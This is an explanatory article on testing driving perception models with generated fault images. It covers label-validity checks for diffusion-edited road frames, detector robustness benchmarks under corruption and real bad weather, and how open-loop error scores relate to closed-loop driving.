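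The harder problem is finding the right entry in the table. A robot in haze receives only a pale image, without a label such as FOG_SLIGHT_015 or FOG_SIMULATION_007. It would need a second network to recognise the fault, and the paper does not describe one. That network would have to distinguish very similar conditions, because the highest and lowest errors in the summary both belong to fog. A cautious designer could instead use the worst result for each family, but those are 0.204, 0.206 and 0.209, so the table would give almost the same warning in poor light, rain and fog.

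The campaign also leaves open how the robot should respond to a warning. An expected error has a size but no direction, so the robot cannot use it to correct its steering. It could slow down, stop or ask for help, and the designer would have to decide how large the expected error must be before it does so.

The paper lists an analysis of speed and resource use on the Jetson among its contributions but reports no timings. Looking up a value in a table takes very little time, but recognising the fault would take longer and would compete with the lane model for the same processor, so a useful timing test would include both.

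### The comparison with random faults

Pasandideh and Rettberg leave a comparison with randomly generated faults to future work, so the campaign does not show how much the language model contributed. It also does not show how much the diffusion model contributed, which they prefer to simple filters because real faults look more complex. Fog generated with the distance formula might have reduced accuracy just as much, with far less computation and a known visibility.

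Pasandideh and Rettberg also recommend retraining the lane model on faulty pictures, which would require strictly separate training and test data. The dataset has about 440 versions of each frame, so a random split would put versions of almost every frame in both sets. The retrained model could then score well by memorizing the track. De Rosa and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their cloud-software experiment by comparing the code itself, not just the function names, with their training data. For pictures, the simplest safeguard is to keep all versions of a frame in the same set.

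A fuller study may follow. The paper describes itself as preliminary work supported by EdgeAI-Trust, a European project on AI for small local computers. The project runs until April 2027, according to FFG's *EdgeAI-Trust*, an entry in the Austrian Research Promotion Agency's project database.

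## How can a tester tell a weak driving model from a flawed test image?

Suppose an image generator adds a dust storm to a frame of a straight road and also bends the road to the left. If a driving model follows the bend, its output won't match the original frame's label, and a tester who overlooks the bend will record a weakness that the model doesn't have.

The JetBot campaign had no control that would have revealed such mistakes, but other researchers have built checks for them and measured how well the checks work.

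### A believable picture with the wrong label

A recorded frame comes with a correct answer, either a person's label or the road position from a simulator. A generated frame doesn't, which software testers call the oracle problem. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to make small changes to labeled pictures and assume the labels still apply. That assumption is safe for added noise, which doesn't move anything in the picture, but much less safe for a diffusion model that redraws the road.

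The correct steering angle can also change when the road stays in the same place. A car on snow may need a different angle because its tyres grip less. Baresi and colleagues left snow and rain out of their generated conditions for this reason.

A picture can look perfectly sensible and still have the wrong label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured how often this happens with image classifiers. Their program started from a generated picture that the classifier got right and altered its latent until the classifier changed its answer. Two people then looked at each misclassified picture, out of 364 assessors in all. They said what it showed, or that it showed nothing belonging to the task. These are the results for a diffusion model with the smaller of two step sizes:

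| Task | Misclassified pictures | Valid for the task | Valid, with the label intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| Ten animals and vehicles | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Pizza | 71 | 70 | 65 |

People confirmed 154 of the 345 apparent failures, or 45%. Nearly every teddy bear picture showed a real object, but in half of those cases it was no longer a teddy bear, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct. Driving frames should be more reliable, because an editor starts from a real frame and isn't searching for a picture that breaks the model. But the gap between the last two columns matters most for roads, since a generator can draw a convincing road that bends the wrong way.

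Flawed pictures also take up a larger share of the failures than of the test set. If *f* is the share of flawed pictures, *q* the rate of apparent failures on them, and *p* the model's true failure rate on sound pictures, then:

$$\text{flawed share of failures} = \frac{fq}{fq + (1-f)p}$$

If 5% of the test images are flawed and a model appears to fail on 90% of those, flawed images account for 32% of the recorded failures of a poor model that fails on 10% of sound images. For a good model that fails on only 1% of sound images, they account for 83%. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an experiment by Riccio and Tonella in which images that made a high-quality system misbehave were more likely to be invalid than those that made a low-quality system misbehave. A filter for flawed images that is good enough for testing a student project may therefore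 be too weak for testing a production system.

### What each check can miss

The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists several studies in which diffusion models produced unrealistic or flawed driving scenes, or ignored a requested detail such as the colour of someone's clothes. Testers have four main ways to catch such images.

For CLIP similarity, the check in the JetBot campaign, one network turns the picture into a list of numbers *u*, another turns its description into a list *v*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

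$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This is a reasonable way to find frames in which the fog never appeared, but not those in which the lane has moved.

Road overlap addresses the position directly. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the clean frame and in the generated one, and the program compares the two masks. The simplest comparison is intersection over union, the area that both masks cover divided by the area that either covers:

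$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a strip of road 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 5 pixels, the original and shifted masks share 95 pixels and cover 105 between them, for a score of 0.905, which passes a threshold of 0.9. A lane marking that moves within the road doesn't change the mask. The filter can also reject valid images, because the segmentation network is a perception model too and may fail to detect the road in thick fog. It will tend to reject the most difficult images, which makes the test easier.

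People can judge almost any kind of flaw, but they are slow and poor at noticing small shifts. Someone comparing two pictures will see that a road now turns left, but probably not that a lane marking has moved by eight pixels. For lane following, it works better to have people mark the lane centre again on a sample of generated frames, without seeing the old label. The distance between the old and new marks measures the label error in pixels.

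The remaining option is a control, in which the tester has the generator redraw clean frames with no fault in the prompt. This catches damage from the redrawing itself, including odd textures that no mask would reveal. It cannot show which frames are bad, and it misses damage that occurs only with the fault prompt. For example, a generator may bend the road when prompted for a dust storm but not when prompted for a clear day.

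| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | A fault that never appeared | A road or lane that moved |
| Road overlap | A bent, widened or missing road | Moved lane markings, false textures |
| Human judgement | Obvious changes of any kind | Shifts of a few pixels |
| Control without a fault | Average harm from redrawing | Damage that only the fault prompt causes |

Some validators measure how unusual a picture is compared with the driving model's training data. Maryam and colleagues decided against these because they overlook label preservation. They also suit camera faults poorly, since a picture taken through a muddy lens is supposed to be unusual. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) instead combines 13 image measures and uses active learning, in which a person labels examples selected by the program, which then learns from those labels. The combination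 did significantly better than validators using a single measure.

Agreement between the driving model's outputs on the clean and generated frames is an unreliable check. Safaei and colleagues made 2,880 comparisons with pictures from their ten generators. In 426 of them (15%), the generated picture looked faithful and the outputs agreed well, but the model had relied on different parts of the generated picture than of the clean one. The exact count depends on their rule for identifying such cases, which ranks the pictures against one another.

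Safaei and colleagues classed one of the ten generators as a failure because its pictures were so far from their targets. Yet it had the best agreement on the drivable road area, with an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for the generator with the most accurate pictures.

### A filter for bent roads

Baresi and colleagues made the most complete attempt to filter generated driving images, first published in 2024 and presented at a software-engineering conference in May 2025. They used the Udacity driving simulator and four lane-keeping models: Nvidia's DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer model built on a vision transformer. The first three are convolutional networks, which build up their output from small neighbouring patches of the image, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the image from the start.

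The team listed 52 conditions, from "foggy" and "dusk" to "Paris" and "seaside". Most are changes of scenery, and only a few, such as smoke, fog and dust storms, count as camera faults even in the broad sense. The team made the images with the three methods described earlier: instruction editing, inpainting, and inpainting followed by an edge-guided redraw, which they call refinement.

Their validator marks the road in both pictures and calculates a similarity score from 0 to 1, called OC-TSS. To choose a threshold, they sorted 150 simulator pictures by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns, then compared scores within and between the groups. They chose 0.9 because they preferred rejecting some good pictures to accepting bad ones. In one example, a picture whose road turned left instead of going straight scored 0.732, while a sound picture scored 0.983.

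The validator rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited pictures, 12% of the refined ones and fewer than 1% of the inpainted ones. The last figure is expected, since inpainting does not change the road.

To test the validator, the team showed people 108 pairs of pictures and asked whether both had the same road. Half were pairs that the validator had accepted and half were pairs that it had rejected, with equal numbers from each method. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

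| | People said same road | People said different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report an error of 3%, which is the 3 bad pairs the validator accepted out of all 87 pairs. A tester who uses the validator needs to know the share of accepted pairs that are bad, which is 3 of 51, or about 6%. The validator accepted 3 of the 23 bad pairs (13%) and rejected 16 of the 64 good pairs (25%).

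With so few pairs, the true share of bad pictures among the accepted ones could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. It may also differ between methods. Only 18 accepted pairs came from instruction editing, so if all three bad ones were among them, that method's share would be about 17%. The paper does not break the three down by method, which would have been useful because instruction editing later produced most of the failures.

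### From two seconds to 12 milliseconds

A simulator needs a new picture at every step, and the diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds to make each one. A test of 2,000 steps, which normally takes 15.7 minutes, took 53 minutes with inpainting and 77 with instruction editing. Instruction editing was the fastest method per picture but the slowest overall, because the program had to replace so many rejected pictures.

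The team therefore used the faster and more consistent CycleGANs, trained to imitate the diffusion models through a technique called knowledge distillation. They chose nine of the 52 conditions and trained one CycleGAN for each combination of condition and method, 27 in all, on 2,000 pairs of simulator frames and diffusion pictures. A CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per picture, and a whole test took 16.0 minutes, about 2% longer than with unaltered frames.

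This solves the speed problem but makes the survey weaker evidence about the test images. People judged pictures from the diffusion models, while the driving models apparently received the CycleGANs' imitations. Even the road in the "inpainted" images may differ, because it has passed through a network that can change it. The method does run the validator on these pictures during the drive. If 6% of the accepted ones were still bad, that would be about 118 of the 2,000 frames in each test. A single bad frame seldom sends a car off the road, but several in a row at a bend could.

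### Six hundred failures, and compared with what?

Nine conditions, three methods and four driving models make 108 simulated drives. In these, the cars left the lane or hit something 600 times. The nine conditions fall into three groups according to how far the pictures were from the models' training data:

| Method | Familiar (sunny, summer, afternoon) | In between (autumn, desert, winter) | Unfamiliar (dust storm, forest, night) | Total |
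|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

Baresi and colleagues report that this is 20 times as many failures as they found with the simulator's own conditions, which include several times of day as well as rain, snow and fog. Their table for those conditions adds up to 31 failures, so the ratio of the totals is 19.4. But they do not state how many drives produced the 31 failures, and the ratio means little without that number.

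The generated conditions caused 600 failures in 108 drives, or 5.6 per drive. If the baseline was one drive per model in each of the three kinds of weather, it consisted of 12 drives with 2.6 failures each, and the generated conditions caused only about twice as many failures per drive. Inpainting and refinement, at 2.7 and 2.6 failures per drive, would then have caused about as many as the simulator. The failure rate would be 20 times as high only if the baseline also consisted of about 108 drives.

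The failures occurred in new places, which is better evidence that the method is useful. For any one model, the simulator's own conditions caused failures in at most 17.5% of the track's 40 sectors, while generated conditions caused them in up to 87.5%. But many of the 600 failures are repeats in the same sector. For DAVE-2, instruction editing in the three unfamiliar conditions produced 74 failures in 33 sectors.

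The 2025 version adds a test of InterFuser, a more capable driving system that uses three cameras and lidar, in the CARLA simulator. In the simulator's default sunny weather, InterFuser drove ten city scenarios without breaking any rules. In the generated conditions, it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles, and its average driving score fell from 84 to 70 out of 100. Changing three larger images at each step takes longer, so these tests lasted 20% longer than normal, compared with more than 20 times longer with the slowest diffusion method.

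For the city, the validator also compared pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, with the same threshold of 0.9 for each. This shows that a traffic light is still in place, but not that it is still red. A CycleGAN that gives the street the colours of a dust storm could also tint or fade the lamp, and InterFuser would then run a light that nobody could have recognised as red. Comparing the lamp's colour before and after the change would show whether this happened in any of the 25 cases.

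### Harder conditions or worse pictures?

Instruction editing caused 411 of the 600 failures, or 69%, though it was used in only a third of the drives. In a second survey, people rated individual pictures for realism from 1 to 5 and gave instruction-edited pictures lower marks than inpainted or refined ones. They saw only pictures that the validator had accepted, so bent roads are unlikely to explain the low marks.

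One reading is that instruction editing creates harder conditions. It can put dust or darkness on the road itself, whereas inpainting puts a night sky above a road that is still in daylight. People may find the inpainted picture more convincing, but it is an easier test and shows a scene that never occurs. On this reading, the other two methods found too few of the driving model's failures.

The other reading is that instruction editing leaves artefacts, such as smeared textures or false edges, that no camera would record. If so, the driving models failed on pictures they will never encounter on the road, and many of the 411 failures are irrelevant to real driving. Baresi and colleagues mention both possibilities. They note that less realistic pictures may mislead a driving model even when the road is in the right place, and that instruction-edited pictures were further from the training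 data.

They measured that distance with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The network had learned from the driving models' training pictures, so it rebuilt unfamiliar ones badly. Its average error for instruction editing rose from 0.074 in the familiar conditions to 0.218 in the unfamiliar ones, while its error for the other two methods stayed between 0.067 and 0.082. Instruction editing caused 35 failures in the familiar conditions, which is within the range of the other methods, and 252 in the unfamiliar ones.

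A tester cannot use this distance to tell a weak driving model from a flawed test image, because a real dust storm and a badly drawn one are both unfamiliar. Baresi and colleagues use the autoencoder's error to pick out difficult conditions, while DAIV, an earlier tool described in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, uses much the same quantity to identify invalid images that a tester should discard.

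Instruction editing caused 362 of 472 failures (77%) in the three convolutional networks and 49 of 128 (38%) in the transformer. The transformer's share is not much more than the third we would expect if the method made no difference. A road that bent the wrong way should have misled the transformer as well, so bent roads probably explain only a small part of the 411 failures from instruction editing. Something in the texture of the images is a more likely cause, since convolutional networks depend more on local detail. Real dust also changes the texture of a road, so these failures may still reveal a weakness in the driving models.

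The familiar conditions can serve as a rough control. Asking for a sunny afternoon changes the scene very little, so failures there come mainly from the redrawing or from weaknesses the driving model already had. Instruction editing caused 2.9 failures per drive in familiar conditions and 21 in unfamiliar ones. Redrawing alone therefore did limited harm when the edit was small, although larger edits may add more artefacts.

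The team also retrained the driving models on a mixture of original and generated pictures. Misbehaviour in the simulator's own conditions then fell by 35% on average and by up to 82% in fog. This suggests that the generated pictures have something in common with the simulator's fog and darkness, which favours the first reading. The evidence is limited, though, because varied training pictures often make a network more robust even when they are unrealistic. Retraining on the original pictures alone for just as long would show how much of the gain came from the extra training.

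Both explanations probably contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did. A tester could estimate this by saving the frames just before each failure and having people rate their realism alongside other frames, without knowing which ones preceded a failure. Harder conditions are the likelier cause if the pre-failure frames look as realistic as the rest, and image artefacts are likelier if they look much worse. Until someone does this, the 411 failures are better treated as places to investigate than as weaknesses in the driving model.

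Some failures can also be recreated physically. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) does this with AI models that describe the inside of a car. A search program finds computer-rendered scenes that a model describes wrongly, for example with luggage in various positions. The evaluation then checks whether the model's descriptions are consistent when it is shown a real reconstruction of the same scene. A tester can also recreate mud on a lens or a dark road at night. A dust storm is much harder to recreate, and it is among the conditions with the most failures in the Baresi study.

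## How do object detectors respond to degraded images?

A fault that makes an object detector miss one pedestrian may leave all its other bounding boxes unchanged, so the test result depends heavily on how the tester scores the boxes.

### From boxes to a score

The tester first matches the detector's boxes with the labelled ones by class and overlap, measured as intersection over union, as with the road masks. Suppose a labelled pedestrian is 20 pixels wide, and the detector's box is the right size but 4 pixels too far left. The two boxes share 16 columns and cover 24 between them, so the overlap is 0.67. That passes a threshold of 0.50 but would fail the 0.70 that KITTI requires for cars.

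Each class gets its own average precision (AP), and the mean over the classes is the mean average precision (mAP). The mAP50 version uses a threshold of 0.50. A stricter version, from the COCO photo collection, averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

Now suppose a detector finds all five pedestrians in clear weather, and fog hides two of them. It still reports the other three and makes no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. In KITTI's formula with 40 levels of recall, the 24 levels up to 60% each contribute 1 and the other 16 contribute nothing:

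$$AP_{\text{person}} = \frac{24}{40} = 60\%$$

If fog lowers a detector's average precision to 60% on one class but leaves it at 100% on nine others, its mAP is (9 × 100 + 60) / 10 = 96%. A reader who sees only the mAP would think the fog did little harm.

A gain in another class can hide the loss completely. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime pictures from the driving collection BDD100K. They then tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from ACDC, a dataset of difficult driving conditions. These are the AP50 scores of one detector, YOLO11m:

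| Class | Clear | Fog | Labelled objects in the fog pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1% | 82.6% | 2,134 |
| Bus | 62.3% | 69.3% | 23 |
| Truck | 63.4% | 65.9% | 401 |
| Person | 63.9% | 57.3% | 238 |
| Average | 68.2% | 68.8% | |

The paper lists YOLO11m's loss in fog as 0% because its formula counts any gain in the average score as zero loss, but the score for people fell by a tenth. The average gives every class the same weight, so one bus in the foggy pictures counts as much as 93 cars. Fog doesn't make buses easier to detect, but the clear and foggy pictures show different streets, and the 23 buses in the foggy ones were probably easy to detect.

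### Fifteen corruptions on street scenes

The standard benchmark for detectors on damaged pictures dates from 2019. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 common corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, at five levels of severity, to three collections of photographs. They averaged the score *P* over all 75 combinations and divided it by the clean score:

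$$\text{share retained} = \frac{1}{P_{\text{clean}}} \cdot \frac{1}{15 \times 5} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

The main detector was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them:

| Pictures | Overlap required | Clean | Corrupted | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 0.50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.50 to 0.95 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
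| Cityscapes (streets) | 0.50 to 0.95 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Michaelis and colleagues attribute the severe loss on Cityscapes partly to its many small objects. The lenient overlap rule may explain part of Pascal VOC's better result, but COCO and Cityscapes share the same rule with each other, and results were still much worse on Cityscapes.

A detector can also retain a larger share of its clean score even when corruption lowers that score by just as many points. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the picture, its COCO score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on corrupted ones. The share retained rose from 50% to 57%, but the corruptions still lowered the score by about 18 points.

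The number of altered pixels did not reliably predict how much a corruption hurt detection. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but had a drastic effect, while fog and brightness changes affect the whole picture but did less harm because they leave local structure intact. Training on additional copies of the pictures, repainted in the style of random paintings, raised the detector's score on corrupted Cityscapes pictures from 12.2 to 17.2, with almost no loss on clean ones. This suggests that the detector had relied too much on texture.

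Fog made with the distance formula gave a steadier decline. Faster R-CNN kept 83% of its clean score at a visibility of about 600 metres, 69% at 300 metres and 51% at 150 metres.

### Sixty-one detectors and three near-total failures

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) extends this kind of test to 61 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to MM Grounding DINO, a 2024 model that finds objects from text descriptions. Its detection half, DetecBench, mainly uses COCO photographs. The main analysis applies the 15 common corruptions and eight newer ones that take account of distance or lighting, all at severity 3, and keeps each detector's worst score:

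$$\text{GAM}_3 = \min_{c}\, \text{mAP}_{c,3}$$

This worst score was very low for every detector, mainly because of three of the newer corruptions: fog that thickens with distance, motion blur from a camera moving sideways, and motion blur from a camera moving forwards. Detectors seemed to fail completely on these. On most other corruptions, their scores were reasonable but still well below their scores on clean images. The paper plots the individual losses without tabulating them, so it gives no average loss to compare with the 50% that Faster R-CNN lost on COCO in 2019.

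Detectors with transformer backbones generally handled corrupted images better than those with convolutional ones, although one modern convolutional design, ConvNeXt-B, came close. Detectors that did well on clean images also tended to do better on corrupted ones. Detector size had only a moderate effect.

When all 61 detectors fail on the same corruption, the tester should look at the images before blaming the detectors. Severity 3 may hide the objects from anyone, or the blur may have moved them away from their boxes. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* defends including the three corruptions on the grounds that they are realistic. People could check for both problems by drawing boxes on a sample of the images. If they also missed most of the objects, the near-zero scores would show little about the detectors. The minimum score is also a poor way to rank detectors when it is close to zero for all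 of them.

### What real darkness does

On real images, night was the hardest condition. The five detectors in the study by Mahin and colleagues lost 50% to 63% of their mAP50 at night, compared with 19% to 35% in rain and at most 3% in fog.

Rare classes inflate the night figure. Buses and trucks make up half of the four-class average, although the night pictures contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's loss was 54% over all four classes, but it works out at 27% over cars and people alone. Some of this loss may also come from the change of streets and cameras. Faster R-CNN lost 28% when Michaelis and colleagues trained it on daytime pictures from BDD100K and tested it on night pictures from the same collection. Mahin and colleagues changed collections and measured a 50% loss for the same type of detector, though their scoring also differed.

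Darkness made YOLO11m miss more people but hardly affected how often its detections of people were correct. Recall fell from 55% in clear daylight to 36% at night, so it missed nearly two out of three people, while precision fell only from 75% to 74%.

The detector's confidence gives little warning of this. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence in its boxes and how often they are correct. YOLO11m's error fell slightly at night, from 0.021 to 0.014, but the measure includes only boxes that the detector reported, so a missed pedestrian doesn't affect it.

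A lower confidence threshold would recover some of the people the detector misses but cause more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can do this while keeping the expected share of missed objects below a set limit. The paper also notes that the real test sets are small (one of them, Foggy Driving, has 101 pictures), which helps explain why testers want to generate more.

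### When the generator changes an object

Checking the road won't catch every labelling error in a generated image, because the generator can erase a cyclist, lengthen a van or add a car while leaving the road intact. The detector is then charged with a miss if it correctly reports nothing where an object was erased, and with a false alarm if it correctly detects an added one.

Reshaping lowers detection scores most for small objects. If the generator redraws a pedestrian 20 pixels wide 4 pixels to one side, a detector that finds the new position exactly has an overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.67 with the original box, which passes four of COCO's ten thresholds. For a car 100 pixels wide, the same shift leaves an overlap of 0.92, which passes nine.

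Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, give some idea of how common such damage is. They edited 4,247 clear street pictures to show fog, rain, night or snow, then removed by hand any with missing objects or extreme, unrealistic changes. They kept the text guidance low, mostly below 2, to limit such mistakes.

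| Condition | Pictures kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2,981 | 30% |
| Rain | 3,449 | 19% |
| Snow | 3,799 | 11% |
| Night | 4,137 | 3% |

The shares count both missing objects and ugly pictures, so they are not label error rates. The two are also hardest to separate in fog. If two of five pedestrians can't be seen in a generated foggy picture, the fog may be hiding them or the generator may have erased them, and a detector that finds the other three scores 60% either way. The distance formula avoids this doubt because the tester knows how much light from each pedestrian gets through the fog.

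Gurbindo and colleagues used the surviving pictures to train the detectors, then tested them on photos of real weather from ACDC. Faster R-CNN's mAP50 at night rose from 34.5% to 41.3%. But its score in clear weather rose even more, from 63.5% to 72.8%, so the generated weather may not have caused the improvement. Two sizes of YOLOv10 showed no clear improvement, and the larger one got worse at finding pedestrians at night.

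### Ways to keep the boxes right

A tester can mask the labelled objects and let the generator repaint only the rest. The original bounding boxes stay correct, but a pedestrian still lit by full daylight stands in a dark street, and fog stops at the pedestrian's outline. The edge between original and generated pixels may itself affect the detector. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), the generator instead paints new objects into real streets. The detector Grounding DINO found these relatively easily, so the researchers also inserted plain white and grey ovals to test whether a sharp edge was enough to trigger a detection.

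Objects painted into an image need new bounding boxes, which can also be wrong. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025) inserted aircraft and other flying objects into pictures of the sky. A diffusion model made the objects look good, but the boxes extracted from its pictures had limited accuracy. Pix2Pix, an older type of generator, filled the given outline completely, so its boxes were accurate, but it had trouble with colour.

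People can also redraw the boxes on the generated pictures. This catches erased, reshaped and invented objects, but it is slow. Even just accepting or rejecting pictures meant looking at almost 17,000 of them for the four conditions above. New boxes can also make a detector look better than it is. An annotator who cannot see the two pedestrians in the fog will label only three, and the detector's score returns to 100%. A safety test still needs the old labels, because the two people are still on the road.

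An automatic consistency check takes much less work. A second detector looks for objects in both the clean and the generated picture, and the program rejects the pair if an object has disappeared or a new one has appeared. But like the road-overlap filter, this check tends to reject the hardest pictures.

Choosing a different generator can reduce the need for repairs. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a collection of drone pictures, reports that diffusion models often change a scene's structure so that its labels no longer fit. It uses img2img-turbo, a one-step image translator, for rain and night instead of prompt-based editing. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also found that hand-written prompts performed very poorly when they made night pictures purely for testing, so they trained CycleGAN-Turbo on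 real day and night pictures from the same collection.

Adding the generated night pictures made the test set better at distinguishing detectors that had trained on night scenes from those that had not. This is a more useful check than realism, because a test set is meant to separate good detectors from bad ones. However, Hashemi and colleagues needed real night pictures to train the generator. Their method therefore reduces the work of labelling pictures more than the work of collecting them, and it would be hard to use for a rare fault that nobody has photographed.

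### Searching for a background that fools the detector

Most of these tests choose a condition and then measure the detector. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, instead let the detector's mistakes steer the generator. They start with a picture of a car, a lorry or a drone and use a segmentation network to mark the object. Stable Diffusion then repaints everything else from a prompt such as an autumn scene with fog. At each denoising step, the program changes the noise ε in the direction that increases the detector's error:

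$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \epsilon}$$

Here *L* is the detector's loss, *z*<sub>t</sub> is the latent at that step, and α sets the size of the change. The object stays the same, so if the detector misses a car, the new surroundings should be the cause.

Zarei and colleagues report that 6.58% of the generated pictures caused a failure. Among 81 such pictures of cars, the detector missed the car in 46, detected something that wasn't there in 27 and gave the wrong class in 24; some pictures caused more than one error. Fog, rain and low contrast often led to misses, while trees and signs often led to false detections.

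The paper doesn't report how many pictures the 6.58% is based on. It equals 5 out of 76, and 76 is the number of car pictures in the paper's similarity table. If the rate comes from those pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. If it comes from the 81 failures, there must have been about 1,230 pictures.

It is also unclear how much the steering contributed, since Zarei and colleagues report no run without it. Repeating the same prompts and seeds with α set to zero would show how often ordinary repainting causes detection errors. The false objects need a separate check because some of them may really be in the picture. Masking protects the original car, but the generator can still paint another vehicle into the background, and Zarei and colleagues mention that some pictures contained unnatural objects.

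### The worst picture and the typical one

A search like this asks whether a picture exists that makes the detector fail. A random sample of plausible faults asks how often the detector fails. Suppose a detector fails on a share *p* of plausible pictures. Even an unguided search through *n* of them finds at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 5,000 pictures, the probability of finding at least one failure is 99.3% for a detector that fails once in 1,000 pictures and almost 100% for one that fails once in 100. The search will almost certainly succeed against both, although the second detector fails ten times as often. Counting failures in a random sample of the same size would easily distinguish them, since the first would fail about 5 times and the second about 50.

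Steering widens the difference because it moves the pictures away from what a camera would usually record and towards whatever makes the detector fail. The 6.58% therefore depends on α and the prompts as well as on the detector, and does not measure how many cars the detector would miss on a real autumn road.

A search is still better for finding rare weaknesses, since a random sample of 5,000 pictures will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Its results are best used to suggest a second test. For example, Zarei and colleagues noticed that failures often came with autumn foliage and seldom with bright green leaves. A tester could photograph the same white car on the same road in summer and autumn, and count how often the detector misses it in each season.

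## When does a perception error become a driving failure?

Most tests of perception models are open-loop. The tester scores the model's outputs on a fixed set of images, so the outputs don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer a real or simulated car. A mistake then changes the car's position, which changes what the camera records next.

Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure how errors build up or whether the car recovers from them. The same average error can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the individual errors are distributed over time.

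### One large error or many small ones

Suppose a lorry 2.5 metres wide drives along the middle of a lane 3.3 metres wide, with 0.4 metres to spare on each side. Its lane model processes 20 frames a second. In frame *t*, the model places the lane centre *e*<sub>t</sub> metres to the right of its true position. The controller then moves the lorry 5% of the way towards the reported centre. If *y*<sub>t</sub> is the lorry's distance to the right of the true centre, then:

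$$y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.05\,(e_t - y_t)$$

Here are three patterns of error over 100 frames, or five seconds:

| Error in the reported lane centre | RMSE | Furthest the lorry moves from the true centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m in one frame, none in the other 99 | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.5 m in every frame, alternating left and right | 0.5 m | 0.03 m |
| 0.5 m to the right in every frame | 0.5 m | 0.50 m |

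An open-loop test that reports only RMSE gives all three error patterns the same score. The 5-metre error lasts a twentieth of a second, so the lorry moves 25 centimetres and then starts to return. The alternating errors almost cancel out. The constant error pushes the lorry over the line after 32 frames, or 1.6 seconds, and the controller doesn't bring the lorry back because it is steering towards the wrong place.

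The result also depends on the controller. One that moves the lorry 10% of the way in each frame would follow bends more closely, but the single 5-metre error would shift the lorry by 0.5 metres and put it over the line. Real controllers also handle the vehicle's heading and steering delays.

Many camera faults cause lasting errors. A knocked camera shifts every frame in the same direction, and dried mud can hide the same part of the lane for an hour. A tester can detect some of these errors in an open-loop test by reporting the average signed error (0.05, 0 and 0.5 metres for the three patterns) and how long each error lasts.

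### How well do open-loop scores predict driving?

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of steering networks. The open-loop tests missed many safety violations that the closed-loop tests found, but large errors in the open-loop tests always led to severe violations in the closed-loop ones. Open-loop testing is therefore useful for rejecting bad models before running them in a simulator, but a good open-loop score is not enough to approve a model.

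Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better, at least for planners, the networks that choose a vehicle's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planning methods on an open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, and a closed-loop one, Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. For NAVSIM's collision score alone, the correlation was 0.45, which could easily be chance with only eight methods. Some very cautious methods ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving too slowly.

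*DriveE2E* (2025) also found partial agreement between open-loop error and driving performance. The model with the largest open-loop error drove worst, but two better models, UniAD and VAD, did not rank in the same order in both tests.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for such disagreements. Recordings show the road from a competent driver's position, but a car that has drifted sees it from elsewhere. Open-loop scores can also penalise a safe path because it differs from the recorded one, and the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car's actions. Closed-loop scores depend on the controller and the simulator's physics.

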